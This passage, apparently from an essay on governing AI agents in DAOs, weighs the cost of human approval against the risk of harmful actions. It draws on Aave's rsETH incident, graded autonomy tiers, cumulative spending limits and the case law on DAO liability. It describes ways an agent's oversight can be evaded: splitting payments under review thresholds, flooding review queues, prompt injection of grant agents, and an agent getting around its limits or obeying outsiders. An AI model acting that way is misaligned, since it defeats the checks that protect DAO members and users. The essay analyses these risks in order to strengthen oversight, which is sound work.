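Attackers also adapt to the rules. If people review every payment above $10,000, a thief will ask for $9,999. A low p may also be a result of review. A DAO that found only 0.2% of its transfers harmful might conclude that approval was no longer worthwhile and stop reviewing. p could then climb back above 0.24% because thieves had noticed that the reviews had stopped.

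L should be the average loss, which can be far above the typical one. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, examined 601 technical exploits that an emergency power could in principle have addressed, and found that fewer than 50 caused about 80% of the losses. Suppose 99 of 100 harmful upgrades lose $10,000 each and the other loses $50 million. The average loss is about $510,000, so a DAO that set L to $10,000 would review far too little.

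Some losses, such as the loss of members' trust in the rules, have no price. Elem and Talmon's cost model includes a term for concentrating power in a few hands, but they caution that such quantities are aids to structured thinking and that a designer can't estimate them with much confidence. Members may reasonably insist on approving certain actions regardless of the calculated result.

The cost of review also depends on how many other requests are waiting. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer whose time on one draft delays everything behind it, and finds that review is worthwhile only above a certain risk of error. For illustration, suppose the first minute of review removes a tenth of the risk of a $50,000 mistake. If a minute costs $2, it is worth spending when the chance of a mistake is above 0.04%. If a long queue raises the cost to $20 a minute, the threshold rises to 0.4%. An attacker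 could flood the queue to raise the threshold, so large payments need a minimum level of review however busy reviewers are.

### Quick to protect, slow to permit

Lowering a deposit cap carries very different risks from raising it. A mistaken cut turns away some new depositors for a while, but a mistaken increase may let an attacker deposit counterfeit tokens and borrow real ones. During an attack, each hour of delay in cutting the cap could cost millions, whereas delaying an increase usually means only some lost business. In the formula, the cut has a small L and a large c, which favours automatic action, while the increase has a large L and a small c, which favours human approval.

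Aave's planned tighten-only agents follow this pattern, and *[ARFC] Aave Risk Framework* proposes the same for the bridges that carry tokens between blockchains. Bridge operators may bypass a timelock to pause a bridge or reduce its limits, but changes that loosen the checks must still go through the timelock.

Morpho, a lending service whose managers run pools of deposits called vaults, already works in a similar way. According to Morpho's *Act as a Sentinel in the Curator App*, a role called the Sentinel can lower a vault's caps or cancel a pending change without delay. It can't raise a cap, and in one live Morpho vault an increase has to wait three days. Morpho's *Roles & Capabilities* rates the impact of a compromised Sentinel as minimal because the role can't add risk. This rating is mostly right, though a thief with the Sentinel's key could obstruct the manager by cancelling every change.

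A change that looks cautious can still harm users. In March 2026, a faulty price cap on Aave lowered the value assigned to collateral, which caused borrowers to lose money. Without approval, an agent should take only those protective actions that can't take or lock up anyone's money. Freezing new loans usually meets that test, but lowering the value of existing collateral or blocking withdrawals does not.

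### Aave's Umbrella pause

This difficulty arose in practice on 18 April 2026, when an attacker forged a message to a bridge for rsETH, a token that the staking service Kelp issues against ether. The bridge released 116,500 rsETH that had been backing copies of the token on other blockchains. According to *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)*, written by firms that work for the DAO, the attacker deposited 89,567 of the released tokens on Aave and borrowed about $193 million against them.

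Aave's Protocol Guardian, an emergency multisig, could freeze rsETH without a vote. *rsETH incident* (2026) reports that the freeze began at 18:52 UTC, 77 minutes after the theft, which is an ordinary speed for such a group. In the 52 interventions that Elem and Talmon could time reliably, small sets of key holders typically contained the damage in about 30 minutes and councils in 60 to 90 minutes, while votes took days or weeks.

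Pausing Umbrella, Aave's safety fund, was slower. People stake tokens in Umbrella to earn extra rewards, and if borrowers leave a shortfall, a contract automatically slashes, or burns, some of the stake to cover it. Stakers who want to leave must give 20 days' notice and then withdraw within two days. By 20 April, the owners of 18,922 of the 23,507 ether-based tokens in the relevant pool had given notice. The incident report recommended an immediate pause, but the Guardian had no power to order one, so the request had to go to a vote of all token holders, which takes at least five days on Aave's current schedule.

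Many stakers objected to the pause proposed in *[Direct-to-AIP] Pause stkwaWETH Umbrella Staked Token on Ethereum V3*. They had accepted automatic slashing for actual losses and a fixed exit process, and a pause would replace those terms with an open-ended wait. Supporters replied that nobody yet knew whether Kelp would spread the loss to rsETH on Ethereum. If it did, the contract might burn the stakers' money before the DAO could look for a better solution.

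Both sides had a point. The pause would protect stakers by stopping slashing, but it would also protect Aave at their expense by stopping withdrawals. According to the incident report, a pause of more than 22 days would make every withdrawal notice expire and restore the full stake as cover for losses.

A five-day vote could still have kept in the fund the money of anybody who gave notice after the theft, since they had to wait until at least 8 May to withdraw it. Slashing was more urgent because it could happen as soon as a shortfall appeared. The danger eventually receded. A later post in the *Pause stkwaWETH* discussion pointed out that the pause still hadn't taken effect and argued that it was no longer needed. By early May, Aave and Compound had recovered about 95% of the unbacked rsETH, according to *[Direct-to-AIP] WETH Unfreeze and LTV Restoration Across Aave V3 Instances*.

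LlamaRisk then proposed giving the power to pause Umbrella to the Protocol Guardian, a group of seven signers, four of whom must agree. *[ARFC] Risk Stewards Cooldown Reduction & Umbrella Pauser Role Reassignment* explains that the DAO had intended this from the start, but that whoever deployed the contracts assigned the role differently. Members would keep control of everything else, including what Umbrella covers, its settings and who holds each role. Neither this plan nor the shorter cooldown in the same document has a recorded vote.

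The Guardian could also lift a pause, because Umbrella's contract gives both powers to one role. The same four people could therefore stop the fund and restart it, with no slower procedure for restarting. Separate roles would be better, and a contract that could suspend slashing without blocking stakers' withdrawals would be better still. The Risk Framework instead proposes a notice period long enough for losses to become clear, and a hold on withdrawals when certain warning signs appear. Stakers could read these conditions before joining, which would address much of their complaint.

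### When a pause does harm

A protective action can also be a mistake. After Aave paused part of an older version of its service in 2023, borrowers who had been unable to repay risked liquidation as soon as the pause ended. The DAO considered a proposal, listed on Goverland, to give them a grace period. In the rsETH incident, the Guardian also froze ordinary ether on six markets as a precaution, and the proposal to lift that freeze came more than two weeks later. At least one user uninvolved in the incident complained, in *My asset is frozen due to an Aave Protocol Governance decision*.

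Members can weigh this harm with a similar sum. Let s be the chance that an alarm is real, A the loss that an immediate pause avoids compared with waiting for a person, and F the cost of a needless pause. An automatic pause pays when

s × A > (1 − s) × F

Suppose people need an hour to respond and an attacker could take $2 million in that time. If a needless freeze costs $20,000, the agent should act even when only one alarm in 100 is real. If the agent would shut down the whole service for days at a cost of $500,000, it should act only when at least one alarm in five is real. The best answer to the objection is therefore to make automatic pauses narrow and cheap.

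Narrow measures seem to work at least as well as broad ones. In Elem and Talmon's 52 cases, measures aimed at particular accounts or functions had an average containment success of 43.5%, compared with 40.4% for those that stopped a whole service or network, and they were slightly quicker. The sample is small and the cases differ greatly, so this doesn't prove that narrower is better. A narrow freeze has to block every way the attacker could move the funds. When the Sonic network froze an attacker's addresses in November 2025, the attacker used signed permissions to move tokens through another address, and 78.5% of the funds were lost.

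The rule for ending a pause matters as much as the rule for starting one. LlamaRisk (2025), in *[ARFC] Ethena USDe Risk Oracle and Automated Freeze Guardian*, proposed an agent that would freeze new loans against the stablecoin USDe if any of several warning signs appeared. One sign was that the reserve for paying people who redeem USDe had not returned to $2 million within 50 blocks (about ten minutes). Repayments and liquidations would continue, and the agent would lift the freeze once the signs had stayed normal for a while.

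LlamaRisk found one past occasion when that reserve ran out. It refilled within 98 blocks, about 20 minutes, so the rule would probably have frozen USDe over a problem that soon fixed itself. An automatic release would have kept the freeze brief, but the later Risk Framework requires a person to lift it, which could have taken much longer. However, an attacker can trick an agent that lifts its own freeze by making the signs look normal again.

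Whether an agent's pause should expire automatically could depend on what it blocks. A freeze on new loans mainly delays business, so it can stay in place until a person lifts it. A pause on withdrawals traps people's money, so it should expire after perhaps 24 hours unless people renew it. The agent shouldn't be able to renew that pause itself, because it could then keep the money locked up indefinitely.

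### A graded scheme

Aave already sets different approval times for different types of decisions. According to Aave, simple changes beyond the stewards' limits can pass in as little as five days, and most other decisions take 13. Changes to the governance system itself need a ten-day vote and a seven-day timelock, compared with a three-day vote and a one-day timelock for ordinary proposals.

A DAO can grade its agent's actions by size, reversibility and frequency. Larger actions raise L, while reversible ones lower it because people can recover part of the loss. Frequent actions require more review in total and lengthen the queue, but they also produce evidence about how often the agent is wrong.

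*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple rule under which an agent asks a person if its confidence is low, the action is irreversible, or the cost is above a set amount. Any one of these conditions is enough to trigger a request, but none works well alone. Nearly every blockchain payment is irreversible, so a DAO that followed the rule literally would have people approving payments of a tenth of a cent. The DAO should consider irreversibility together with the size of the payment. Low confidence is a useful extra reason to ask, but an agent should never skip a required approval because it is confident, since an attacker may have persuaded it to be.

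The scheme below is an illustration for a DAO with a treasury of about $10 million.

| Action | Agent acts alone | Agent acts after 72 hours unless vetoed | People approve first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Up to $1,000 each and $10,000 in any 30 days, to listed recipients | Up to $10,000 each and $30,000 in any 30 days, to listed recipients | New recipients and anything larger |
| Settings | Small steps within a range that members have set | Larger steps within that range | Anything outside the range |
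| Pauses | A freeze on new business in one market, after a listed warning sign | None | Lifting a freeze; blocking withdrawals for more than 24 hours |
| Code upgrades | None | None | An independent check, a member vote and a seven-day timelock |
| The agent's own powers | Giving up a power | None | Any new power or higher limit, with the longest vote and timelock |

The $50,000 grant falls in the last column, where a co-signer can approve it. The fuller review in the earlier transfer example becomes worthwhile at around $250,000. The 72-hour column is useful only if someone is likely to notice a bad payload within that time.

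*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests an order for applying such rules. Software first blocks anything on a forbidden list, then allows anything on an approved list, and sends everything else to a person. The order matters because an action nobody foresaw goes to a person by default.

The agent can also save people's time by looking up missing facts before it asks. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, the best policy is to keep searching until a certain number of attempts have failed, then ask a person. If an answer costs $100 in reviewers' time and waiting, and a search costs $2, another search is worthwhile while its chance of success is above 2%. This applies to facts such as an invoice number, but not to permission, which an agent can't get by searching.

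#### Why upgrades can wait

A code upgrade can affect all the money in a contract, so L is very large. Suppose an upgrade has a 1% chance of a fault that would lose $20 million, and an independent check and vote would catch half of such faults. Approval would then save $100,000 on average. It would cost about $51,000 if the process took 13 days, delay cost $100 an hour and the check cost $20,000.

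An urgent repair may reverse this result if the DAO can't stop the losses while people review it. If a bug is losing $50,000 an hour, waiting 13 days would cost more than $15 million. A pause that stops the losses, which Compound lacked in 2021, reduces the hourly cost of waiting and lets people review the repair properly. A DAO that gives its agent a narrow power to pause therefore has less reason to let the agent change code in a hurry.

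Madhwal and colleagues found that one delegate can often meet the quorum alone, so the vote on an upgrade may also be a weaker check than it looks. The independent check should come from someone who neither wrote the upgrade nor holds most of the votes.

### Splitting payments and cumulative limits

An agent that split the $50,000 grant into 50 payments of $1,000 could avoid both review and a veto. If each payment has a 1% chance of harm and review has a 60% chance of stopping it, having a person review one payment saves $6 on average, which is less than the reviewer costs. Although correct for each payment, this calculation is misleading for all 50 together, because if a thief controls the agent, every payment is harmful and the DAO loses the full $50,000.

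So the calculation has to cover everything the agent could do before somebody stops it. In the scheme above, the limit of $10,000 in any 30 days does this. A limit per calendar month would be weaker, since an agent could spend $10,000 on 31 March and another $10,000 the next day. The limit should also cover every token in the agent's wallet, and all recipients together, because one person can open many wallets. If the DAO runs several agents, they need a shared limit as well.

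Members can set the limit by comparing the average loss with the cost of the reviews it saves. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that somebody takes over the agent, and members would notice within a month. With a limit of $10,000 a month, the average loss is $200 a year. If the limit spares people 120 reviews a year at $50 each, it saves $6,000 a year. But if nobody reads the agent's records for six months, a thief could take $60,000, and the average loss rises to $1,200 a year.

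Existing systems use total limits of this kind. TokenLogic (2026), in *[Direct-to-AIP] April 2026*, asked Aave's members to renew the allowances that a steward draws on to exchange treasury tokens. A steward that has used up its allowance must ask the members to renew it. For lending, Gauntlet's *risk parameterization and controls* describes how the newer version of Morpho can cap a vault's total exposure to one source of price data. In the older version, managers set a cap for each market and had to add up the total themselves. Settings also need a total limit, because small changes can compound into a very large one.

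### Earning more freedom, and losing it

A good record can justify a higher limit, but it may need to be longer than people expect. If an agent has made 300 payments and none was harmful, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1% (at the usual 95% confidence level). To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the agent would need about 3,000 payments with no harm.

Those figures hold only if reviewers notice every harmful payment. If they miss half, as they did in several of the experiments described earlier, it takes about 600 clean reviews to show that fewer than 1% of payments are harmful. Payments that nobody checks add little to the record, so the DAO should keep reviewing a random sample after it stops approving each one.

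*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a way to think about the size of that sample. It gives the average cost per action as

T(a) = c_r × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa)

where a is the share of actions without review, c_r is the cost of one review, h is the harm expected from one unreviewed action, and β measures how much errors build on earlier errors that nobody caught. If β is zero, the DAO should review everything or nothing. If errors do build up, some review pays even for minor actions. In the book's example, an agent whose expected harm is about a third of the cost of review should act alone 78% of the time. At 80% of the cost of review, the share falls to 8%, and above 100% it falls to zero. The authors offer this as a conceptual model, not an estimate from data, and it assumes that review catches every error.

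A DAO that followed the first of these figures would review about 44 of an agent's 200 monthly payloads, and would need about 14 months to collect 600 clean reviews. That is slow but probably about right for a large increase in authority. If members could then lower their estimate of the plausible rate of harm from 1% to 0.5%, the payment size at which a co-signer becomes worthwhile would roughly double, from about $14,000 to $28,000 on the figures used for the grant. Members could raise the limit in similar steps.

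An agent's record is evidence only about similar work by the same system. Three hundred correct payments of $100 don't show how the agent would handle a $100,000 request from a skilled fraudster, and an attacker may wait until the limit is high enough to be worth the effort. Before raising the limit, the DAO should also test the agent with simulated attacks of the size it would face under the new limit. If the agent gets a new model, new instructions or a new data source, the DAO should return it to its earlier limit until it passes those tests again.

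Members can judge new powers more easily one at a time. When ENS extended the permissions for managing its endowment, the proposal listed each new operation, including which tokens the managers could exchange and on which service. An agent's mandate could likewise list specific powers, such as "deposit this token on Aave", instead of "manage the treasury", which could include almost anything.

The agent must have no part in setting its own limits, including by voting on them. Any increase must also wait for a delay before it takes effect. Morpho's *role and capabilities* describes the older version of its vaults, in which an owner can lengthen a timelock immediately but must wait to shorten it. Gauntlet explains that in the newer version, a reduction must first wait out the existing delay. Otherwise, a thief could cut a seven-day timelock to zero and empty the vault a minute later. The same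 rule suits an agent's spending limit. A guardian should be able to cut it at once, but nobody should be able to raise it without the full wait.

How much freedom an agent loses should depend on what went wrong. If it overpays an invoice by $50, members might halve its limit while they find the cause. They should suspend the agent immediately if it tries to get around a limit, uses a wallet it has no permission to use, or follows an outsider's instructions, even if no money is lost. Any of these suggests that p is much higher than anyone thought, and a contract that blocked the agent this time may not block the next attempt. Software can order the suspension, since it is a protective action, and people can decide whether to lift it.

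Some powers should end even if nobody has misused them. In November 2025, the emergency multisig of StakeWise, a staking service, recovered $20.7 million by destroying tokens in an attacker's wallet and reissuing them to the DAO. Elem and Talmon report that the team then started a vote to give up that ability. A DAO can avoid relying on such restraint by making every mandate expire after, say, six months. The agent would then need approval before acting again, unless members had reviewed its record and voted to renew the mandate.

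## Legitimacy and legal responsibility

In the calculations so far, human approval is a way to get better decisions. If an agent made fewer mistakes than its reviewers and cost less, the calculations would favour dropping the reviewers. Some members would still object, because they own the treasury and think they are entitled to make the decisions about it. A good record doesn't remove this objection, just as doubling your savings doesn't make it right for someone to have invested them without asking.

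### When members hand over the power themselves

The argument is hardest to apply to a DAO whose members chose the agent. Suppose the members are given a full description and vote to let a language-model agent award grants of up to $50,000 on its own. They keep the right to dismiss it by an ordinary vote. A year later, the agent awards a grant that most of them dislike.

The agent has probably not violated the members' entitlement, because members were entitled to choose who decides. People often delegate decisions to fund managers and elected treasurers. If members could never do this, they would have less control over their own affairs, so their entitlement can't require a person to approve each payment. But it does set conditions on delegation, which real DAOs may not meet.

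Members who delegate their votes have to know who or what will cast them. Arbitrum's delegates lent votes to a pool of people and later complained that they had never agreed to lend them to a pool of agents. An operator who replaces an agent's model or rewrites its instructions gives members the same reason to complain.

Members also need a practical way to take power back from an agent. In the 11 DAOs that Madhwal and colleagues found to have unreachable quorums, members could not vote to dismiss one. A mandate that expires avoids this problem because it ends without a vote.

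Even if an agent is easy to dismiss, dismissing it does not recover the money it has already spent. If the agent can spend the whole treasury in an afternoon, the right to dismiss it the next day gives little protection. The argument from entitlement therefore supports a cap on total spending, however good the agent's judgement is.

Some of the people an agent affects never had a vote. The borrowers who lost money when Aave's conventional system set a wrong price may not have voted for that system, and Lido's customers have no vote on changes unless they also hold LDO. Members can give up their own say but can't consent for these people, who need a warning, a way to leave or a right to compensation.

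In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, Schneier proposes a stricter principle, that democratic uses of AI should empower individuals and not automate the decisions of a central authority. On that view, a voting agent for each member is better than one agent for the whole treasury, even if members freely chose the single agent. This seems a sensible default, but as an absolute rule it would stop members from choosing to delegate, as many clubs and companies do when they appoint a manager.

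### Buterin's objections to rule by AI

Vitalik Buterin wants AI to help members vote but rejects what he calls "AI becomes the government". According to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*, he expects a weak AI in that role to produce slop (mass-produced, poor material) and considers a strong one "doom-maximizing".

Buterin had made a related objection on 19 February 2026, after a developer known as Sigil described an agent that could earn its own money, improve itself and copy itself. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) reports that he opposed "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AI. "Feedback distance" seems to mean the gap between what an AI does and a person's chance to respond. He argued that a long gap produces slop instead of solutions to people's problems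 with today's systems, and raises the risk of an irreversible outcome that is bad for humanity with more powerful ones.

These are mainly arguments about results. A defender of a particular grant agent could answer the complaint about slop by showing that its grants were good, but that record would not answer the worry about strong AI, because it would come from a weaker system. Buterin comes closer to an argument about entitlement when he says that Ethereum exists to liberate people, not to create something that acts by itself while their own situation stays the same or gets worse.

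His objections are strongest against an agent that nobody can correct, and weaker against one with a small budget whose payments people check every day. The second kind of agent may have a shorter feedback distance than a human committee that reports once a year. Prior approval is one way to keep this distance short, but prompt review and an easy way to dismiss the agent also help.

CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”* reports a separate post in which Buterin made a more practical objection, that applicants will use prompt injection to try to get money from an AI that allocates funding. He preferred a system with human jurors. The prompt injection objection would weaken if models became reliably resistant to it, but the objection about feedback distance would not.

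### Schneider's constitutional agents

Nathan Schneider was also sceptical of AI in governance but has reluctantly come to see a place for it. He is concerned about "implicit feudalism", the tendency of online communities to be run by administrators who control the server and are accountable to nobody. He and colleagues at Metagov earlier developed a remedy called "modular politics". Communities would run on software that held the administrator's powers and let members add modules, such as a referendum or a randomly selected jury.

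That software had to be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result. Otherwise, Schneider feared, power would drift back to whoever had the technical skill to run the server. But the systems were hard to build, and few communities adopted them. People found ways to obey clear rules while defeating their purpose, and this happened a good deal in DAOs that used Aragon's tools.

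Besides the work of managing AI, Schneider was concerned about its biases. Most proposals have a model act as a neutral official, for instance to summarise a debate, but its training gives it biases that undermine its claim to neutrality. Schneider credits two developments with changing his mind. Anthropic guided its Claude models with a readable essay of nearly 30,000 words instead of a long list of commands. Users of OpenClaw, a program that lets an agent operate a computer, showed that agents could manage technical systems from instructions in ordinary language, although the agents also caused plenty of mayhem.

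Under his proposal, each community writes a constitution in plain language and gives it to a bot with administrative powers. The constitution can include the community's values as well as exact rules, such as the majority needed to amend it. The bot works out how to apply both. It might run votes or hand all authority to a person, if the constitution says so. Members could have a fixed check on the bot, such as the power to override it by a supermajority.

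A constitution in plain language would help members know what they were handing over, since far more people can read three pages of prose than a smart contract. It would not tell them exactly how the bot would behave, because a language model can interpret the same sentence differently at different times. Schneider is also writing about social platforms, where a moderator can usually undo a mistaken ban, while members can't count on reversing a mistaken payment from a treasury.

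Unlike most of Schneider's communities, a DAO already has contracts that enforce votes without an administrator. It could let the agent interpret the constitution but keep the override and the spending limits in those contracts. If the agent had to interpret the override clause, a misreading could leave members with no remedy.

The majority needed to override the agent also matters. Suppose 60% of votes oppose a grant that the agent has approved. The grant would fail in an ordinary vote, but it goes ahead if an override needs two-thirds. The agent then has more authority than a majority of the members. Letting a simple majority override the agent would leave control with the members, provided that enough of them voted.

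### If a few people already rule

Defenders of agents can reply that DAO members don't govern themselves now. Two delegates often hold half of the delegated votes. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, an investor alleges that Lido's founders created one billion LDO tokens, put 36% in the treasury and gave the other 64% to themselves and early investors. He also alleges that the founders and early institutional investors still own a majority of the tokens, which would let them decide every vote.

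A small holder whose vote never changes a result loses little influence when an agent replaces two large delegates. This is a good reply to anyone who treats a token vote as self-government, but it doesn't show that the agent would serve small holders any better. Someone still has to choose the agent's instructions, and it may well be the same two delegates, whose influence would then be harder to see.

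If one delegate can meet the quorum alone, a vote to hand power to an agent may record only that person's choice, which weakens the claim that members agreed to it. A DAO could require a higher quorum for that vote than for ordinary business. In many DAOs the proposal would then fail, which may be the right result if so few members have considered it.

### Who answers for a harmful action

Unlike the few people who run a DAO, an AI agent has no legal personality and can't be sued. Someone harmed by its decision has to find a person or organisation behind it to sue. The main American cases on DAOs don't involve AI agents, but they show whom a court might hold liable.

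#### Ooki DAO

A company called bZeroX ran a trading service on Ethereum and held keys that let it change the code and control the funds. In August 2021 it transferred control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives in the United States, alleged that the founders expected this to put the service beyond regulators' reach.

Ooki DAO never appeared in court to answer the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), so Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California entered a default judgment in June 2023. In doing so, he assumed that the CFTC's properly pleaded facts were true. *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023) holds that the DAO was an unincorporated association and therefore a "person" under commodities law. The CFTC (2023) reported a penalty of $643,542, permanent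 bans on trading and registration, and an order to shut down the DAO's website.

#### Lido DAO

Andrew Samuels bought about 132 LDO tokens in 2023, sold them at a loss and sued. He claimed that Lido DAO should have registered the tokens as securities, and that four investment firms were liable as its partners. A company arguing Lido's side in court replied that Lido was just autonomous software without human management.

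Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that argument in November 2024. On the facts alleged, Lido held votes, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 employees, which he called "the actions of an entity run by people". Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership whether or not they intend to. General partners are normally liable, jointly and individually, for everything the partnership owes.

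Three of the firms stayed in the case because the complaint described them as active in governance. Paradigm had reportedly guided Lido's development, Andreessen Horowitz had announced that it would take part in governance, and Dragonfly had voted to sell itself more tokens. The judge dismissed the claim against the fourth, Robot Ventures, because the complaint alleged little more than that it had bought tokens. He decided only that Samuels had alleged enough to proceed, and did not decide whether any of the firms was a partner.

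A case about the DAO that became Ooki involves conduct closer to what an agent might do. Users sued for negligence after losing cryptocurrency in a phishing attack. Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack* reports that in March 2023 another California court found that people alleged to hold governance tokens could be partners, and so potentially liable for the loss. That ruling, too, came before the court had considered any evidence.

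#### From the DAO to the developer

Suppose an agent pays out $1 million of customers' money by mistake. The table separates what courts have decided from what seems likely to follow.

| Who | What courts have decided | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| The DAO | It can be a "person" under commodities law (Ooki, unopposed); it may be a partnership (Lido, allegations only) | It would answer for an agent it had authorised, much as for any other tool |
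| Voters and large holders | Claims against them as partners could proceed | They could owe the whole $1 million, even if they opposed the payment |
| Signers | Nothing in these cases | Their control could make them partners, and signing without reading could be negligent |
| Operator | Nothing in these cases about AI agents | It could be liable for careless operation or for breaking its contract with the DAO |
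| Developer | Nothing in these cases about AI agents | It could be liable for careless design, though less plausibly if others changed the agent |

If five firms turned out to be partners, the claimant could seek the full $1 million from one of them, which could then pursue the others for their shares. The claimant would choose a firm that is easy to find and able to pay. A DAO can also refund people voluntarily, as some of Aave's members proposed for borrowers, but a refund doesn't settle who was legally at fault.

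A fully autonomous agent would strengthen a DAO's argument that it is "just software", because fewer people would be voting or managing. The argument would probably still fail, because somebody deployed the agent and somebody receives the profits. Judge Chhabria relied partly on the allegation that Lido's founders had set up the system.

### Does approving an action expose a member more?

Suppose a delegate can approve the agent's $50,000 grant or leave the vote to others. Under Samuels's theory, the delegate's liability depends on whether they take a meaningful part in running the business, not on whether they approved this grant. Partners are liable for the partnership's debts even if they voted no or didn't vote, so a delegate who votes every week gains almost no protection by abstaining once.

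A holder who has never taken part in governance has more to lose by starting. The judge dismissed Robot Ventures from the case because the complaint didn't show that it had taken part in governance. But the judge also wrote that evidence might narrow the partnership to the founders, or widen it to everyone who had voted or even everyone who held LDO. A first vote could therefore increase a passive holder's risk of being treated as a partner, though no court has settled which holders count as partners.

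Careless approval may create a separate risk, because a co-signer who approves a payload without reading it might be negligent in their own right. A guardian who sees a warning and doesn't use the veto might be negligent too. None of these cases decides either point. Voting to give the agent its authority could also count as participation, so members can't expect to escape liability by empowering an agent and then ignoring it.

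Still, current law gives cautious holders a reason to stay away, even though oversight depends on their taking part. Goldman, in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, suggests forming the DAO as a legal entity that protects its investors, such as a corporation. The entity would still be legally responsible for the agent, but members could check the agent's work with much less fear of losing their own savings. bZeroX had been a limited liability company, so its founders may have given up that protection when they moved to a DAO.

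### The UK guidance on agents that move money

On 24 November 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, published its expectations for AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The document addresses financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop or deploy agents in financial services. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the regulator wants agents to have clear limits that protect consumers.

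*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) explains that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an AI system even if another company supplied it. They should understand how much autonomy it has and be able to control its risks as they arise. When an agent goes beyond giving information and starts to move money, arrange loans or make investment decisions, the business behind it must work out which of those activities need authorisation. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) stresses that a company can't avoid this by calling itself a technology provider.

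The guidance is not addressed to DAOs, but whether a business needs authorisation depends on what it does, so calling itself a DAO does not exempt it. A DAO that uses an agent to pay its own maintenance team is probably not providing a financial service. A company that sells UK consumers an agent to manage their tokens might be, as might an identifiable group that runs a lending service for them. These are inferences from the general approach. Enforcement would be difficult if nobody could identify the operators.

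The guidance may also affect DAOs through the companies they deal with. The FCA asked firms to consider whether to accept payments from a digital wallet that an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on. An exchange that serves a DAO might therefore ask who authorised the DAO's agent and what it is allowed to do. The DAO could give a good answer by pointing to a published mandate with limits in a contract.

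More rules may follow. The FCA says it doesn't plan extra regulations for AI and will rely on existing ones, but PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported in October that the regulator was planning a framework for agents' identity, authority and accountability. A new UK regime for cryptoassets also begins on 25 October 2027, according to Buckingham Capital Consulting's *FCA regulatory priorities for payment firms 2026*.

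Even for ordinary payments, the law firm Freshfields (2026) noted in May that there was no guidance on who is liable when an agent exceeds its customer's spending limit. It suggested that regulators might copy the rules for people tricked into sending money to a fraudster, under which the sending and receiving payment companies usually split the refund, up to £85,000. A payment straight from a smart contract may involve no such company, so copying those rules wouldn't help a DAO much.

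### The EU's human-oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. Most of the agents described so far would fall outside that class. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes some financial ones, such as judging an individual's creditworthiness, but not managing a treasury or setting a deposit cap. Aave lends against collateral and does not assess the borrower. A system that only follows rules people wrote may not count as AI under the Act, which could exclude some conventional agents altogether.

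Grants could be an exception, because the list includes AI that recruits or selects people for work. An agent that picks individual developers for paid work might qualify as high-risk, depending on the arrangement, even though it looks like a treasury tool. Linklaters' *Payments in 2026* describes a European Commission proposal to delay the high-risk rules until December 2027.

Where Article 14 applies, people must be able to oversee the system effectively, including by overriding its output or stopping it, so an agent that nobody could stop would not comply. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action beforehand, so an agent with a spending cap, a monitor and a working off-switch might comply.
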